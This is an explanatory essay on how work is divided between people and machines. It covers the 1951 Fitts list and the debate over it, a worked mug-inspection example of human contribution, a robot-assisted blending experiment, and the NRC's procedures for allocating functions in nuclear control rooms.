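# How task design determines whether human cognitive strengths help a joint human-machine system

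## Dividing work between people and machines

In system design, function allocation means deciding which parts of a job people will do, which parts machines will do, and which parts they will share. Engineers do it for cockpits and reactor control rooms, hospitals do it when they buy software that reads scans, and drivers do it when they choose between a paper map and spoken directions. A driver with a good sense of direction who knows the area fairly well has to keep matching the road to a paper map, and so quickly notices when the river is on the wrong side. If the same driver uses spoken directions and enters a street of the same name in the next town, they may take three or four wrong turns before anything seems odd, because following the directions doesn't require them to use their sense of direction.

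Designers often keep a person in an automated system because people are known for their judgment or for improvising when the plan fails. But the person may not actually contribute these strengths, and discussing whether they do requires a few terms.

### Functions, tasks and the joint system

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has had to define its terms because its staff check how applicants divide work between people and machines. The glossary of its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012) defines a function as a process or activity that a goal requires, and a task as a group of activities with a common purpose, often close together in time. A function does not specify who or what performs it. For example, getting a car to an address is a function, and choosing the route is a lower-level function within it. Tasks follow once someone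 has assigned these functions to a person or a machine. If the driver chooses the route, reading the map is a task. If a navigation device chooses it, the driver's tasks are typing in the address and listening to the directions.

People and machines can share a task to different degrees. A device can propose a route and wait for approval, or run the whole trip and hand back control in certain circumstances. The degree of automation rises as the machine does more of the work, and as it moves from gathering information to analysing it and then to deciding and acting.

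A joint system is the people and machines that do a job together, judged by their combined result. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods argued for this view using the example of an imaginary computer consultant. The user starts a session, the machine requests data, the user fetches them, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. The designers concentrated on making the solution usually right. They left the user to fetch data and filter out bad answers, without designing that role. Woods pointed out that the filtering may be difficult and that the design doesn't help with it. The user is also responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the solution. Woods saw a danger that such users would either reject everything or never override the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

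Task design means the choices that determine a person's part in the work: their role, the order of the steps, the information they see, the pace, the feedback, and the authority and time they have to act. The builders of the imaginary consultant made most of these choices without noticing.

### Ability, performance and contribution

A person's ability is what they can do under good conditions, and their performance in a given task often falls short of it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky introduced it. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the correct past tense, whereas someone who speaks only English and cannot follow a sentence of Mandarin lacks the knowledge. Failure in one task is therefore not enough to show that a person lacks the ability, and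 a person who succeeds under good conditions may do worse under poor ones, such as at four in the morning.

A person's contribution is how much their involvement improves the joint result. This is what an employer or a patient has most reason to care about, but it can't be determined directly from ability or performance.

Suppose a pottery makes 1,000 mugs a day, of which 100 are cracked. A camera catches 90 of the cracked mugs and wrongly rejects 10 of the 900 sound ones. An inspector who taps each mug and listens to the ring catches 70 of the cracked mugs and never rejects a sound one. Whether the inspector catches a cracked mug doesn't depend on whether the camera does, so the inspector also catches seven in ten of those the camera misses. Where should the pottery put the inspector?

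The factory might send the camera's rejects past the inspector for confirmation at the speed of the belt. The inspector has no time to tap the mugs, so he or she waves every reject on to the bin. The joint result is then the same as the camera's alone, because the ten cracked mugs that the camera missed are already in their boxes.

Slowing the belt, so that the inspector can tap the rejects and reprieve any that ring true, at least puts the ability to use. It also makes things worse. The inspector rescues the 10 sound mugs but, missing three cracks in ten, reprieves 27 cracked ones as well. The pottery does better if it gives the inspector the other pile, the 900 mugs that the camera passed, where the tapping turns up 7 of the 10 remaining cracks. (That is nine times as much tapping as before, and the pottery might reasonably decide that seven mugs are not worth it.)

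| Arrangement | Cracked mugs caught, of 100 | Sound mugs passed, of 900 | Right decisions, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector alone | 70 | 900 | 970 |
| Camera alone | 90 | 890 | 980 |
| Inspector confirms rejects at belt speed | 90 | 890 | 980 |
| Inspector taps rejects and can reprieve them | 63 | 900 | 963 |
| Inspector taps the mugs the camera passed | 97 | 890 | 987 |

The arithmetic behind the last column is general. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, describe each case by whether the person's own judgment, the machine's output and the final decision were right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Write $X$ for the truth, $A$ for the machine's output and $F$ for the final decision. Cases where $A$ and $F$ are both right, or both wrong, cancel out when one subtracts the machine's accuracy from the joint accuracy,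 and what remains is

$$\Pr(F=X)-\Pr(A=X)=\Pr(A\neq X,\ F=X)-\Pr(A=X,\ F\neq X).$$

A person's contribution is the number of machine errors they repair minus the number of machine successes they undo. The reprieving inspector repairs 10 errors and undoes 27 successes, a net loss of 17 mugs a day. The inspector on the other pile repairs 7 and undoes none, a net gain of 7. Even someone very good at the work can contribute nothing if the machine's errors never reach them or reach them too fast.

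The total number of correct decisions is a crude measure, though, because a camera that passed every mug would still be correct on 900 of 1,000. Sensitivity and specificity therefore need to be reported separately. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that a person or machine catches, which for the camera is 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of non-targets that it correctly passes, here 890 out of 900, or about 99 per cent. Passing a cracked mug that will hold hot tea is a worse mistake than throwing away a sound one, so a pottery may accept some loss of specificity to gain sensitivity. According to Campagner and colleagues, acting only when both person and machine raise the alarm may help when targets are rare, because it cuts false alarms, while acting when either raises it may help when targets are common.

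### Augmentation and synergy

Two comparisons are commonly used to judge a joint system, and they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) define augmentation as the person and machine together doing better than the person alone, and synergy as the two together doing better than either the person or the machine alone.

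The inspector at the fast belt passes the first test, augmentation, because the joint system gets 980 mugs right and the inspector alone gets 970. But the inspector did nothing, and the joint system only ties with the camera alone, so the whole gain came from the camera. An experiment that measures only augmentation therefore cannot show whether the person contributed anything. This matters a good deal in practice, because Vaccaro and colleagues found augmentation without synergy when they averaged over many experiments, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same split for generative AI.

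Synergy is the natural standard if the system's owner is free to use either the person or the machine alone. Woods set this standard in 1985, requiring the whole to do better than either element could. But as Vaccaro and colleagues note, law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and then the useful question is whether the machine helps the person who has to be there anyway. Some jobs also need both parties, so the synergy comparison has no baseline for them.

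A person can contribute to a joint system without producing synergy. The person contributes if the combination outperforms the machine alone, but synergy requires the combination to outperform the better of the two. If the machine is better, any positive contribution from the person produces synergy. If the person is better, the combination can easily outperform the machine and still do worse than the person alone, in which case including the machine is what needs justification.

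### Reliance and feedback

Reliance is how far a person follows a machine's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, separate it from trust, which is an attitude. Someone can distrust a system and still have to follow it. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct output and rejects wrong output. Accepting wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting correct output is under-reliance.

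A good score does not show that reliance was appropriate. The inspector at the fast belt follows the camera in every case, and does well only because the camera does. To judge whether reliance was appropriate, a researcher needs the person's answers from both before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a definition of over-reliance that requires both answers, since it counts only cases in which the person started with the right answer and dropped it for wrong advice. This excludes people who had no idea at first and accepted a wrong suggestion. The broader definition includes them, so over-reliance figures from different experiments do not always measure the same thing.

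Without outcome feedback, which means learning the right answer after each case, a person has little chance to learn which of the machine's outputs to doubt, however capable they are of learning this. Drivers eventually get this feedback because they find out whether they have reached their destination. The inspector at the belt gets none, because the rejects go into a skip and nobody breaks them open to check.

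### Two views of human strengths

On one view, people and machines have strengths stable enough to guide how work is divided between them. The best-known statement of this view is the Fitts list, which set out in 1951 what people and machines each did better. NRC reviewers still check that an applicant has assigned functions so as to use human strengths and avoid human limitations. Their guidance gives the example of a plant that needs an action within seconds of a pump trip (a sudden shutdown of the pump). The designer should probably automate that action, because operators are unlikely to notice the trip and respond in time. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all NRC staff, still define function allocation by the "unique strengths" of each side. They add that machines now rival people at some tasks that once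 seemed uniquely human, and that allocation may have to depend more on context.

The opposing view is that what a person contributes depends on how the human and machine are arranged. Woods compared a decision system to a pattern in perception, which is more than the sum of its parts, and called this arrangement "a critical determinant" of how the whole performs. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) went further and rejected the question of who does what. (The first half of the title abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at".) They criticized the substitution assumption, which holds that a machine can take over one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so designers would do better to ask how people and machines can get along together. For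 example, the driver with spoken directions lost the habit of watching for the river when the device took over choosing the route.

The mug example does not settle this dispute, because a believer in stable strengths can also account for the results. The inspector's contribution ranged from minus 17 to plus 7 depending on the arrangement, but each figure can be calculated in advance from two fixed facts: the inspector catches seven cracked mugs in ten and rejects no sound ones. Sensible allocation by strengths has always involved some calculation of this kind. The harder question is whether the catch rate stays at seven in ten. An inspector who knows that the camera has already passed a pile, and who finds only about one crack in every hundred mugs, may start to tap less carefully. If that lowers the catch rate to three in ten, the designer who allocated by strengths relied on a figure that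 the allocation itself made wrong.

### Evidence that could separate them

The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the people and the machine the same and change one feature of the task. Either the same people work under both arrangements, with half starting on each so that practice does not favour one, or the experimenter randomly assigns people to arrangements. Since nothing else differs systematically, the task design caused any reliable difference in the result. Ideally the experimenter also measures the person and the machine working alone, to tell whether the better arrangement produced synergy or only harmed performance less.

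Such an experiment can also provide evidence of stable strengths. If people keep roughly the same advantage over the machine across many arrangements, designers can use it to allocate tasks. Weaknesses can be stable too. Firestone gives the example of chimpanzees raised around English speakers, which do not learn to speak. This might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one sign language instead. It still failed to master the grammar, which made the case for a missing ability much stronger. The same reasoning applies to the operator and the pump. If no display or training gets the response time down to a few seconds, the limit is a human one and the designer should plan around it. Without this kind of test, anyone can explain away the failure of a supposed human strength by blaming the conditions.

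Comparisons across years are weaker. If the pottery installs its camera in spring and complaints about cracked mugs halve by autumn, the cause could also be a new kiln, the departure of its two slowest inspectors, or the remaining inspectors' six months of practice. Comparisons between systems have a similar problem, since two potteries that divide the work differently also have different clay and staff. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have recorded, but they seldom record all of them.

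Still, controlled experiments are usually short, and their subjects know they are being watched. An afternoon in a laboratory will not show whether a division of work erodes a skill over two years of ordinary shifts, so a before-and-after comparison at a real workplace may be the only evidence available. Accidents are even harder to learn from. Investigators can often establish in detail what the operators saw and did, but they cannot test how the same crew would have done that day with a different task.

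## The 1951 list of human and machine strengths and the dispute over it

In the summer of 1950, ten American psychologists visited air traffic control centres, questioned controllers and pilots, and then met for ten days in August to draft a research plan. The plan was for the Air Navigation Development Board, the government body planning the next generation of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), is 84 pages long, mostly about displays, voice radio and experimental method. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited it, and what people now call the Fitts list takes up about half of page 10.

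Before the psychologists could recommend research on human abilities, they needed some idea of what people would be doing in a system that did not exist yet. So in their third chapter they compared people with the machines of the day and wrote eleven statements about what each could do better.

| People surpass present-day machines at | Present-day machines surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast to a control signal, and applying large forces smoothly |
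| Perceiving patterns in light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly and then erasing all of it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Highly complex operations, with many things going on at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

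(The summary at the front of the report counts speed and power separately, which makes twelve.)

Some of these statements rested on measurements. Experimenters had blindfolded pilots in flight, disoriented them, and then shown them the instrument panel. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start correcting the aircraft's attitude, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The group admitted that other statements in the chapter were little better than informed opinion. For instance, it suspected that people cope with overload better than machines, because automatic telephone exchanges had failed completely during disasters in which switchboard operators would probably have got some calls through.

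### What the rest of the chapter contains

The pages around the 1951 list qualify it heavily. They begin with four roles that people might have in a future control system. People might only build and maintain fully automatic equipment. They might watch over automatic equipment and take over when it fails. They might do a few critical tasks, such as planning and deciding, while semi-automatic machinery does most of the work. Or they might keep doing most of the critical work themselves, with better displays, computers and radio links than they had in 1950.

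Fitts's group criticized having people watch a machine and take over when needed. They wrote that monitoring is "one of the worst kinds of work situations" if the person has to stay alert. People with nothing to do for long stretches get bored and sometimes fall asleep. An alarm would not fully solve this, because a controller cannot make a sensible decision in an emergency without already knowing what the traffic was doing just before it. The group concluded that human tasks should keep people active and be interesting in themselves.

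They also proposed reversing the usual arrangement by having machines monitor people. Railways already worked roughly this way, with staff keeping the trains moving and automatic equipment serving as the main safeguard against collisions. The equivalent in air traffic control would be equipment that prevented a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, warned in his foreword that readers might dispute this view of human monitors. The group offered the view as a hypothesis and suggested testing it in power plants and at military lookout posts.

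The chapter attaches conditions on training or task design to several of the human strengths, but the list omits them. These conditions matter most for the later dispute. People are very good at sizing up a complex situation quickly, especially if the data are displayed in a pictorial or familiar form. An experienced controller can exercise good judgment in an emergency unlike any before it, if the employer selected and trained that controller properly. Human flexibility is fully available only if the engineers have designed the overall system around the people in it.

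### The eleven statements in 2026

Every statement compares people with "present-day machines", meaning those of 1951, and the group added that nobody could foresee what later machines would be able to do. The strengths listed for machines still hold for computers and robots, which react faster than people, apply force more evenly, repeat a routine without getting bored, erase stored information completely, calculate better and do more things at once.

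The 1951 list's column of human strengths has not held up. Instruments can now detect single photons, so people no longer have the advantage in sensing faint light. Computers store far more than any person, and search engines and language models can often find the relevant fact in more material than anyone could read. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) noted that computers could already beat people at face recognition and lip-reading under certain circumstances, and that machine learning had given computers a form of inductive reasoning. No one had built a machine that could reason inductively by 1951, but most AI systems in 2026 get their abilities by learning from examples.

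Improvisation and judgment are harder to score. The 1951 group argued that a machine tries only the kinds of solution its designer planned for, but an AI agent whose first approach fails can now write a new program that no designer anticipated. On a hospital ward, where improvising may mean moving equipment around or calming a frightened patient, people probably still have the advantage. The group defined judgment as drawing on similar past cases to deal with a new one, and called it a "nebulous" ability. De Winter and Dodou note that by 2000 statistical formulas already competed with human judgment in some kinds of prediction. So none of the six statements about human strengths can still be relied on as a general claim, though several still hold for particular tasks.

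De Winter and Dodou nevertheless argued that the list holds over time, since people in highly automated systems still keep track of the larger picture by perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising. They based this partly on the unfulfilled promises of strong artificial intelligence from the 1960s. That argument was reasonable in 2011 but is much weaker now.

Researchers still write lists of the same form. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) adopts the Fitts framework's view that people generally excel at perception, judgment and adaptability, and machines at speed, consistent force and repetitive precision movements. All six items have close counterparts in the 1951 table. Mol and colleagues also tested whether such a list is a good guide for a particular job, and their results are at the end of this section.

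### From a list to a division of work

A list of strengths does not yet tell anyone how to divide a job. A designer who wants to get from one to the other has to assume four things:

1. It is possible to say what people and machines are good at without saying what the task is.
2. The job breaks down into functions that a designer can assign separately.
3. Giving one function to a machine leaves the other functions as they were.
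4. Each function should therefore go to whichever side performs it better.

Fitts's group never put the argument in this form, and described their statements as a starting point. But Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who has written about automation since the 1970s, complained that many of his colleagues had treated the list as gospel. According to a 1997 review cited by de Winter and Dodou, the practitioners it covered still used the list or a variant of it more than any other technique for allocating functions.

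### Strengths without a task

Hancock and Scallen (1996), in *The Future of Function Allocation*, doubted that a designer ever knows enough to apply the list. They argued that at every point in the design process, too much about the future situation is still unknown to describe all the tasks in the list's terms. Fitts's group had seen part of this problem and asked for research that would measure people and machines on the actual tasks of traffic control. The data were slow to arrive, and Jamieson and Skraaning cite a critic who observed in 1985 that allocation methods still relied on the assumption that such data would exist.

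Dekker and Woods made a stronger claim than Hancock and Scallen, rejecting the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". Better data would answer Hancock and Scallen's objection but not this one, because if a strength changes with the arrangement, measuring it under one arrangement is little help in predicting it under another.

The conditions in the 1951 chapter give Dekker and Woods some support, but a defender of the list could reply by adding such conditions to it. The claim that people size up situations quickly may be false in general, but it could be true and stable if limited to situations shown on a pictorial display. The list would get longer as conditions were added, but it would still be a list of strengths.

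De Winter and Dodou objected to the longer list. They judged the Fitts list as a scientific theory, by criteria that included simplicity, fit with the facts and generality, and argued that a model which captures every relevant variable loses the generality that made the original useful. One of their examples is a model used to set the time between messages to a car driver. It estimates the driver's workload from age, speed and the curvature of the road, and they doubted that its intricate calculations would work outside the laboratory. This is a fair objection to elaborate models, but a weaker defence of the short list, because a general statement that omits the condition on which it depends will lead to wrong advice whenever the condition fails.

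Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002), in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, proposed a replacement, the un-Fitts list. They thought the original list dwelt on human shortcomings and encouraged designers to compensate for them. Their version describes what people and machines need from each other. Machines have little sensitivity to context and can recognize only the kinds of change they have categories for, so they need people to keep them aligned with the situation and to repair those categories when the world changes. People are highly adaptable and sensitive to context, but they create machines to help them stay informed and to correct their perceptions.

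This list is an improvement in one respect, since a designer who reads it will think about the connections between the two sides. But "people are highly adaptable" is as unconditional as anything on the 1951 list. People may not be adaptable when the display hides what the machine is doing, or when they have only four seconds. The newer list has also dated in the same way as the old one. Machines whose builders entered their categories by hand have limits that systems trained on billions of examples don't share, or share to a lesser degree. Woods, Dekker's co-author, was one of the list's four authors, so in the same year he rejected fixed strengths in one paper and helped write a list of them in another.

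### The trouble with comparing

In 1963, Jordan accepted that the facts in all the existing versions of the list were correct, but he objected to comparing people with machines at all. Such a comparison requires describing both in the same terms, which in practice are engineering terms such as speed, force and error rate. But once someone has described a function in those terms, an engineer can usually build a machine that performs it better than a person. The comparison therefore leads designers towards removing the person, whatever they intended. Jordan and those who followed him preferred to treat people and machines as complementary.

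Fitts had reached much the same conclusion by 1962. He reasoned that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and someone should be able to use that model to build a device that performs the function as well or better. An inability to build the device "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology. On this view, the human column listed functions that psychologists did not yet understand.

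De Winter and Dodou called the paradox fallacious because the list credits people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. Their objection is much weaker now, for the reason already given. Fitts's own version also needs amending, because engineers have used examples of human performance to build machines that recognize faces and write essays without first understanding how people do these things. As a result, the list of human strengths has shrunk faster than psychologists have learned to explain them.

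Comparing people with machines is useless only if the comparison is the whole of the design. A designer can find that a machine is better at a function on average and still want a person involved, because the two make different mistakes, as the pottery's camera and inspector did. Jordan's paradox is a problem for the rule that each function goes to the better performer, but much less of a problem for someone who uses the comparison to predict how a person and a machine will perform together.

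### What happens to the rest of the work

The substitution assumption has drawn the most criticism. In a later book, Dekker argued that using a strength of computers creates new human strengths and weaknesses, which designers often fail to anticipate, rather than simply removing a human weakness. One way this happens, according to Lee and Seppelt in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, is that automation changes the type and extent of the feedback operators receive. A person who no longer performs a function also loses what they saw and felt while performing it.

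Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, state that substitution works only when the parts do not interact and there is no appreciable wear and tear. Most jobs, unlike a light bulb, don't meet the first requirement. They describe a study of anaesthetic teams who had to use new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass operations. The equipment did part of the monitoring but also added work. The teams could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only with a particular screen arrangement, which the machine did not provide by default. So before each operation technicians plugged in the cables, labelled every channel, zeroed the pressure sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and opened that window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen.

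The 1951 report contains similar cases. Fitts's group noticed that after control centres installed new flight-tracking boards, assistants in most centres could no longer see what the controller was doing. The assistants therefore had less chance to help, and they stopped learning the controller's job by watching. The group thought the government might soon have to set up special schools to replace this training. It also warned that pilots who rely too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in manual control.

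De Winter and Dodou emphasize these passages and argue that critics have presented points already in the report as discoveries. They agree with Hancock that more people cite the report than read it. Critics have also sometimes been careless with it. Hollnagel and Dekker portray Fitts as wanting to engineer the worker, and as support they quote him as regretting that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The sentence comes from a nineteenth-century textbook by Charles Dupin. Viteles quotes it in the foreword as an example of the older attitude, then welcomes the newer principle that engineers should make machines to suit people.

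This supports the report more than it supports the list. The new boards caused trouble because they affected training, and the list does not account for how one function affects another. A designer who followed only the list could have approved the boards without considering the assistants. De Winter and Dodou concede that the list does not model such problems.

Some transfers may have only small side effects. Substitution may be close enough to true for a function with few connections to the rest of the work, such as adding up a column of figures that nobody needs to look at again. Dekker and Woods give a reason to look for interactions, but a designer has to find out how large they are in a particular job.

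### What to automate

As an alternative to the list, Dekker and Woods recommended turning automated systems into "team players" that help coordinate the work, so that people and machines could get along. The human factors researcher Gavan Lintern replied that people who abandon a concrete interest in function allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. Sheridan complained that no one had yet defined human–machine cooperation in useful terms. De Winter and Dodou add that theories of complementarity give no explicit answer on whether to automate a given function, and are hard to prove wrong.

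Some critics see these complaints as hair-splitting, but an engineer with a budget and a deadline still has to decide whether a valve closes automatically. The advice to make people and machines "get along" applies after that decision, or at best alongside it. The 1951 list at least makes recommendations, which can turn out to be mistaken.

Practitioners have not found the list much help either. In 1993 Robert Fuld, drawing on his own design experience, called formal function allocation problematic and frustrating. Hancock and Scallen were most worried that nobody in the field replied to him. Fuld later described function allocation as a useful theory but not a practical method. At a professional meeting in 1997, five prominent researchers debated whether anyone could ever allocate functions rationally. Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998) summarized the debate in *Can The Allocation of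 Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done*. Cummings, an engineer at Duke University and MIT, wrote that more than 60 years of attention to the problem had produced little progress.

De Winter and Dodou defended the list as a theory that explains the allocations engineers have already made, and explicitly not as a guide for making new ones, which makes their defence easier to accept. As evidence they pointed to aviation, robotics and cars, where machines usually collect the data and run the automatic controls, while people identify the state of the system, diagnose faults, plan and decide. The list fits that pattern, but so does the much cruder explanation that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. In 1951, and for decades afterwards, the rest was largely diagnosis, planning and decisions. Distinguishing the two explanations would require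 cases in which engineers could have automated a function but chose not to because people were better at it, and a general resemblance between the list and existing systems doesn't provide any.

The rule that each function should go to the better performer also leaves out much of what designers care about. It doesn't cover functions that both sides perform equally well or equally badly. It also gives each function to one side permanently, although a system can pass a function back and forth as the workload changes. Fitts's group themselves listed cost, training time, maintenance and the length of a controller's career among the things to consider, and supposed that any fixed budget probably had one best combination of people and equipment. Later work has moved in this direction. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and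 colleagues, who concluded that allocation is fundamentally a matter of exploring the trade-offs between alternative divisions of the work. A designer taking that approach would draw up several divisions and compare them as wholes, and the list might help the designer think of options.

Fitts would probably not have minded criticism of his list. In 1962 he wrote that he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

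### Splitting a task with a robot

Most of this dispute has gone on without experiments. Testing whether the list gives good advice requires dividing the same job between people and machines in different ways and measuring the results.

Mol and colleagues did this at Delft University of Technology with a simulation of blending, in which a worker grinds damage off a surface such as a fan blade. A robot arm held a rotary tool with handlebars over a horizontal screen, on which black rectangles represented the damage. Pressing on a rectangle wore it away. Nothing happened below 5 newtons, about the weight of half a kilogram. Above that, the rate of removal rose linearly with force up to 40 newtons. Pressing where there was no damage, or none left, created new damage, which the experimenters called overblending.

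The job has two parts, moving the tool to the right place and pressing. This gives four possible divisions, and each of the 26 participants worked under all of them, in an order that the experimenters balanced across the group:

| Who positions the tool | Who presses | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The manual baseline |
| Person | Robot | Speed and overblending no better than manual; the division that participants liked best |
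| Robot | Person | Speed and overblending no better than manual; more overblending than with the roles reversed, and the most frustration |
| Robot | Robot, with the person supervising | Fastest, with the least overblending; low ratings for autonomy and engagement |

Mol and colleagues inferred from the Fitts list that people should position the tool and the robot should press. This split reduced overblending compared with the reverse, although the statistical evidence was modest ($p \approx 0.04$) and the two splits took about the same time. Participants found it less tiring and less frustrating than the reverse, felt more useful, and rated it above doing the whole job by hand. The experimenters took these results as compelling evidence that the principles behind the list remain relevant.

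As advice about which of the two mixed arrangements to choose, the list did well. As advice about performance, it did not do so well, because neither mixed arrangement beat a person working alone with the tool. In the terms of the previous section there was no augmentation in speed or accuracy, though there was a real gain in comfort, which may be reason enough to buy the robot if the alternative is a workforce with damaged shoulders. And the best performance came from giving the robot both parts. (The experimenters had tuned the robot to work near the limit of what a person could physically achieve, and had planted errors for the supervisor to stop by pressing a button, so the size of its lead partly reflects their own settings.)

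The four conditions also allow a rough test of whether the two functions are separable. Let $T$ be the time to finish, with the first subscript showing who positions the tool and the second who presses, $H$ for the human and $R$ for the robot. If positioning and pressing were independent, handing the positioning to the robot would save the same amount of time whoever did the pressing:

$$T_{HH}-T_{RH}=T_{HR}-T_{RR}.$$

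In the experiment, it saved no detectable time when the person pressed, but a good deal when the robot pressed. Mol and colleagues compared the conditions in pairs and did not test whether these two savings were equal, so the evidence that they differ is only suggestive. It does fit the mechanism they propose. When the person pressed too lightly, the robot had to go back over the same spot. Mol and colleagues also suspect that people struggled to match their force to a movement they had not chosen.

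The robot positioned the tool in both the fastest arrangement and the most frustrating one. The two arrangements differed in who did the other half of the job, so a ranking of people and robots at positioning alone would not have predicted this result. The participants were mostly young men who worked briefly on an abstract task, and the pattern might be different in a factory, especially where someone supervises the robot for eight hours a day.

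## How functions are allocated in a nuclear control room

Anyone who wants to build or modify a reactor in the United States has to allocate functions and give the NRC the technical reasons for their choices, even though function allocation may be weak as a theory.

Removing heat from the reactor illustrates the procedure well because people, computers and natural physical processes all do part of it. In most American plants, water heated by the fuel runs through thousands of thin metal tubes inside large vessels called steam generators. Water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, slightly radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam, which can carry it out of the building. The crew must then shut off the damaged steam generator while the others keep cooling the fuel, which still gives off several per cent of its full-power heat just after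 the nuclear reaction stops.

Dickerson and colleagues use a tube rupture to show how the work is divided among automatic systems, operators and natural processes. The plant will probably trip the reactor (stop the nuclear reaction) automatically. If it doesn't, the operators trip it by hand. After the trip, the operators follow written procedures to stop the main feedwater to the damaged steam generator, close its steam valves and drains, and redirect the auxiliary feedwater to the intact ones. Meanwhile, natural circulation, in which hot water rises and cooler water sinks, keeps water moving past the fuel without anyone controlling it.

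### From a goal down to a valve

The NRC asks designers to work down from the plant's two goals, protecting the public and generating power. Protecting the public requires several safety functions, including removing heat.

The designer next lists every way the plant could perform the function. It can remove the heat through the steam generators or by feed and bleed, in which pumps push cold water into the reactor while a relief valve lets hot water and steam out. The designer then breaks each method down into systems and then into components, until reaching a single relief valve or a single human action.

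For each high-level function, the designer also states its purpose and how to tell whether it is needed, available, running, working, and able to stop. For cooling through the steam generators, a rising coolant temperature might show that the function is needed, water in the auxiliary feedwater tank that it is available, flow in the pipes that it is running, a falling coolant temperature that it is working, and another cooling system taking over that it can stop. Whoever performs the function will need all of this information, so the control room should show whether water is flowing through a valve as well as whether the valve is open.

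### Choosing a level of automation

Designers then ask two questions about each function, which go back to NRC research from 1983: must the plant automate it completely, and can it? In *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, the designer has to divide up any function for which either answer is no. According to Dickerson and colleagues, very few functions get a yes to both. If a function needs complete automation but can't have it, the designer should probably change the plant rather than give the function to an operator, because the analysis has shown that it is unsuitable for a person.

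For functions that people and machines can share, the NRC distinguishes five levels of automation. Redirecting the feedwater after a tube rupture could work at any of them:

| Level | How the feedwater might reach the intact steam generators |
|---|---|
| Manual control | Operators work out which steam generator is leaking and set the pumps and valves |
| Shared operation | The plant starts the pumps, and operators set the valves |
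| Operation by consent | Operators order the computer to run the whole sequence, and supervise it closely |
| Operation by exception | The computer runs the sequence unless a predefined situation arises, such as two leaking steam generators, in which operators take over |
| Fully automatic | The computer runs the sequence in every case |

The NRC's reasons for choosing a level of automation only partly follow the Fitts list. Automation is suitable when the response must be very fast, when the action repeats often or when control must be very precise, which are all criteria consistent with the 1951 list. A person should perform the function if it needs human knowledge and judgment. But the NRC gives two further reasons for using a person: to keep operators aware of the situation in case they have to take over, and to prevent boredom. Neither requires the person to be better at the function.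 A designer could find that a computer sets the feedwater valves faster and more accurately and still leave them to the crew, because operating the valves keeps the crew aware of where the water is.

Assigning a function to people because it needs judgment is close to circular, since the NRC offers no test for whether a machine could supply that judgment. In practice, operators test the allocation later, when they try to do the job.

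### Adding up the job

When a function is automated, the NRC wants the applicant to count monitoring it, noticing when it degrades and taking over if necessary as part of the operators' work. The automatic trip, for example, adds to the operators' job because they have to check that it happened and be ready to trigger it themselves.

The applicant also has to assess the combined workload of the tasks it has assigned to the operators. Confirming the trip, finding the leaking steam generator, isolating it and redirecting the feedwater may be reasonable tasks individually but too much for two people to do together within the same 15 minutes.

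To find out, analysts write a detailed narrative of each task and list the alarms, displays and controls it needs. For the most safety-critical actions they compare the time the crew needs with the time the plant allows:

$$T_{\text{required}}+T_{\text{margin}}\le T_{\text{available}}.$$

The available time comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves in the accident. The required time is the sum of the times for small steps such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking a valve, and analysts may assume the use of only those displays that would still be working. Suppose the crew has 30 minutes to isolate the steam generator and needs 20. With a margin of 8 minutes, the total is 28 and the allocation passes. If the owner then replaces the wall of gauges with computer screens, and the operators spend 4 extra minutes finding the right pages, the total rises to 32 and the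 allocation fails. The operators are as able as before, but the designer now has to improve the screens, automate some of the steps or add a person to the shift.

### Trying it out on licensed operators

The last major check before the plant adopts the design is a simulator test of the whole system, including the people. The NRC's conditions for this test are stricter than those of many laboratory experiments. The people running it must have had no part in the design. The participants must be licensed operators who are representative of the plant's staff, and the applicant may not pick its best crews or anyone who took part in earlier evaluations. The simulator must reproduce the control room's lighting, noise and data delays. Crews train until their performance is stable, but they may not train on the test scenarios. The test must also include crews of the minimum size the plant allows.

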